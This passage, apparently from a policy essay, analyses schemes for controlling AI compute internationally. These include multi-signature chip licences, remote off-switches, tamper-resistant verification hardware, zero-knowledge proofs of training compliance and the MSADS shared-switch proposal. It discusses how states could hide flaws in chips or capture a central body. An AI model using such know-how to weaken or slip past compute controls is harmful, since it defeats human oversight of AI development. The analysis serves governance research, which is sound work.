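If a licence needs signatures from *k* of *n* keyholders, the chips stop when *n* − *k* + 1 keyholders refuse to sign. With nine keyholders, the possible trade-offs include the following.

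| Signatures needed to run the chips, and keys a thief must steal | Refusals needed to stop the chips |
|---|---|
| 9 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 9 |

Requiring five of nine keyholders to sign is a reasonable compromise if the United States and China hold one key each and the review conference chooses the other seven keyholders. Even acting together, the two powers would need three other keyholders to refuse to sign before they could switch off a South Korean laboratory, and three others to sign before they could keep an illegal project running. They would probably resist, because they would lose the quick control that Article VII seems to offer them.

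Several existing proposals are at the opposite end of the scale. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would discourage withdrawal by letting the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, though they leave these out of the draft. Plan A, a 2026 proposal for an agreement between the same two countries, relies on a similar threat. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from China. China's data centres would be in Canada and would need messages from the United States.

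Plan A has no central regulator that could abuse its power. Rodriguez and Cox report that each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified what they did, and that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes an agreement meant to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. But either country could shut down the chips in the system by refusing to sign, and the threat to do so would be a powerful means of blackmail. Either could use it in a quarrel over tariffs, restrained only by the fear of retaliation. A third country with chips in the system but no key of its own could not retaliate.

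Another way to prevent this is to remove discretion. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish chips that enforce the same fixed rules on every user from chips that let some party restrict a particular user more or less at will. With fixed rules, a Director-General could not single out a laboratory that had embarrassed him. He could still try to change the rules, so the chips should accept an update only if enough keyholders have signed it.

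Some rules could be protected from later changes. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses a fallback version that later updates could not override. It might guarantee, for example, that a hospital could always run the model that reads its scans. But nobody could repair a security flaw in the fallback version without the users' cooperation. A version that guaranteed too much would also prevent the governing body from responding to new dangers.

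All of this depends on the chips working as claimed. A country that designed the licence mechanism could hide a flaw in it and use the flaw to restrict other countries' chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest passing everything through two security processors, one from each rival bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Countries outside both blocs could trust the result as long as the blocs did not collude. But under the MIRI draft, those countries have to fear collusion between the United States and China, so they would need a processor or an inspection team of their own.

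Inspectors could also take apart one in every thousand finished chips, chosen at random. If somebody had altered 1,000 chips, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of them. Aarne and Petrie also propose publishing the methods for overseeing production, so that outside researchers could look for weaknesses.

This technology is not ready. Petrie's off-switch is only a design for future chips, and Petrie leaves open who should authorise the chips' use. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that mechanisms able to withstand covert tampering by capable states were two to five years away. A 2024 estimate had given the same range, and they knew of no significant progress since. Less secure versions might be available within months. Until more secure ones exist, the treaty should forbid remote shutdown without several signatures, and the body should rely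 on inspectors to confirm that chips are off.

### Proof without disclosure

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company might use one to prove that a training run stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP and used only permitted methods. Inspectors would not see the company's code or data, so they could not steal them.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) presents such a method for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The company first commits to its data and rules by publishing digital fingerprints of them. The proof shows that the training followed those rules without revealing the examples or the calculations. If the company uses forbidden data, skips a step or exceeds a quota, the proof should fail except with negligible probability. The method covers only a kind of fine-tuning that adjusts a small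 part of a model, which is much easier than proving how a large model was trained from the beginning.

Inspectors could check larger runs by repeating parts of them in a data centre that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that the centre could report whether a company's declaration was correct without revealing anything else. But the centre would need the company's code, which in some futures could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. The sealed areas of chips that MIRI examined in June 2026 might protect the code during the check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says this approach could be very useful for international agreements, but its security would again depend on trusting the hardware.

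The United States and China would resist any exception to the technical body's duty to share everything with them. Giving the body only a "yes" or a "no" would have the considerable political advantage of needing no exception, because the body could share everything it received and still reveal very little. Negotiators could also amend Article IV so that a valid proof led to automatic approval, and inspectors could then no longer refuse a run without giving reasons.

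Such proofs still cannot show that a company has no second, undeclared data centre, so challenge inspections would remain necessary. They also would not stop a Director-General from imposing bad rules. He could demand proof that nobody had trained a model on papers criticising his inspections, and he could enforce that rule as reliably as any other. Private verification could even encourage him to add rules, because each one would be easy to check and few people would see the effects. The rules should therefore be public, and companies should be able to challenge them before the panel.

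### Many hands on the switch

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS), published in 2026, takes the danger of a tyrannical central body more seriously than most blueprints do, though the body it proposes would be unusually powerful. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would bring most of the world's advanced computing into a few secure sites and supervise AI development there. It could punish a violation by cutting off a state's access to the best models and, in the most serious cases, to computing in general. Harsher measures would need more votes.

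MSADS tries to make this concentration of power safe by letting member states stop development without the organisation's consent, even if somebody captured the organisation. Members could vote to pause development, and they would share a remote off-switch for the computing sites. About 30 per cent of them could activate the switch, though the blueprint allows for a higher figure. As a last resort, any state with the means could bomb the sites, which would stand far from cities for that reason.

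The threat of force comes from an earlier idea called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the view that states would threaten to sabotage any AI project they saw as an imminent danger to their survival. MSADS applies the same threat to the international body.

The organisation would start with a structure like that of the European Coal and Steel Community. It would have a strong executive, but states could constrain it on important decisions and a parliament could dismiss it, which is a workable way to remove the organisation's leaders. The organisation could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and building defences, under continuous oversight by national authorities. Yet MSADS omits the coal and steel treaty's court, where companies could sue. A laboratory that the organisation treated unfairly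 would have to convince a large group of governments to stop everyone's AI development on its behalf.

Letting so many states vote to use the switch could invite sabotage. If every UN member joined with one vote each, 58 of the 193 could activate the switch at the 30 per cent threshold. The 58 least populous members have less than 1 per cent of the world's people. They are unlikely to act together spontaneously, but a great power that had fallen behind could try to buy their votes, and a bloc of poorer states could threaten a shutdown to win a larger share of the computing. MSADS's threshold would stop a handful of states from abusing the switch, but not a well-funded coalition.

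Deadlock is also a risk, mostly when restarting. If the switch worked through licences, the chips of 193 members would need 136 signatures to keep running, so 58 governments could keep them off indefinitely by refusing to sign, even if they agreed on nothing else. Someone who fears extinction may accept this, because the system fails by stopping AI. But the same sites would also run ordinary services such as the hospital's scans, and the harm from a long shutdown would grow every day. A better rule would let 30 per cent of members stop development for fourteen days, require a majority to extend the stop, and leave existing models running.

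Bombing is a much worse check than a shared switch. Only a few countries have the missiles, and each would judge its own evidence, as under the MIRI draft. A state could claim that the organisation had become a tyranny when its real complaint was that it had lost a vote. It might also be mistaken, since this kind of deterrence depends on states noticing dangerous progress and interrupting it in time, which MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies as a central assumption. To know whether the central body had gone wrong, members would have to see how it was using its AI, and a captured body would have every reason to hide that. MSADS would monitor all contact between the AI systems and the outside world, but this would help only if members received the records directly instead of through the organisation.
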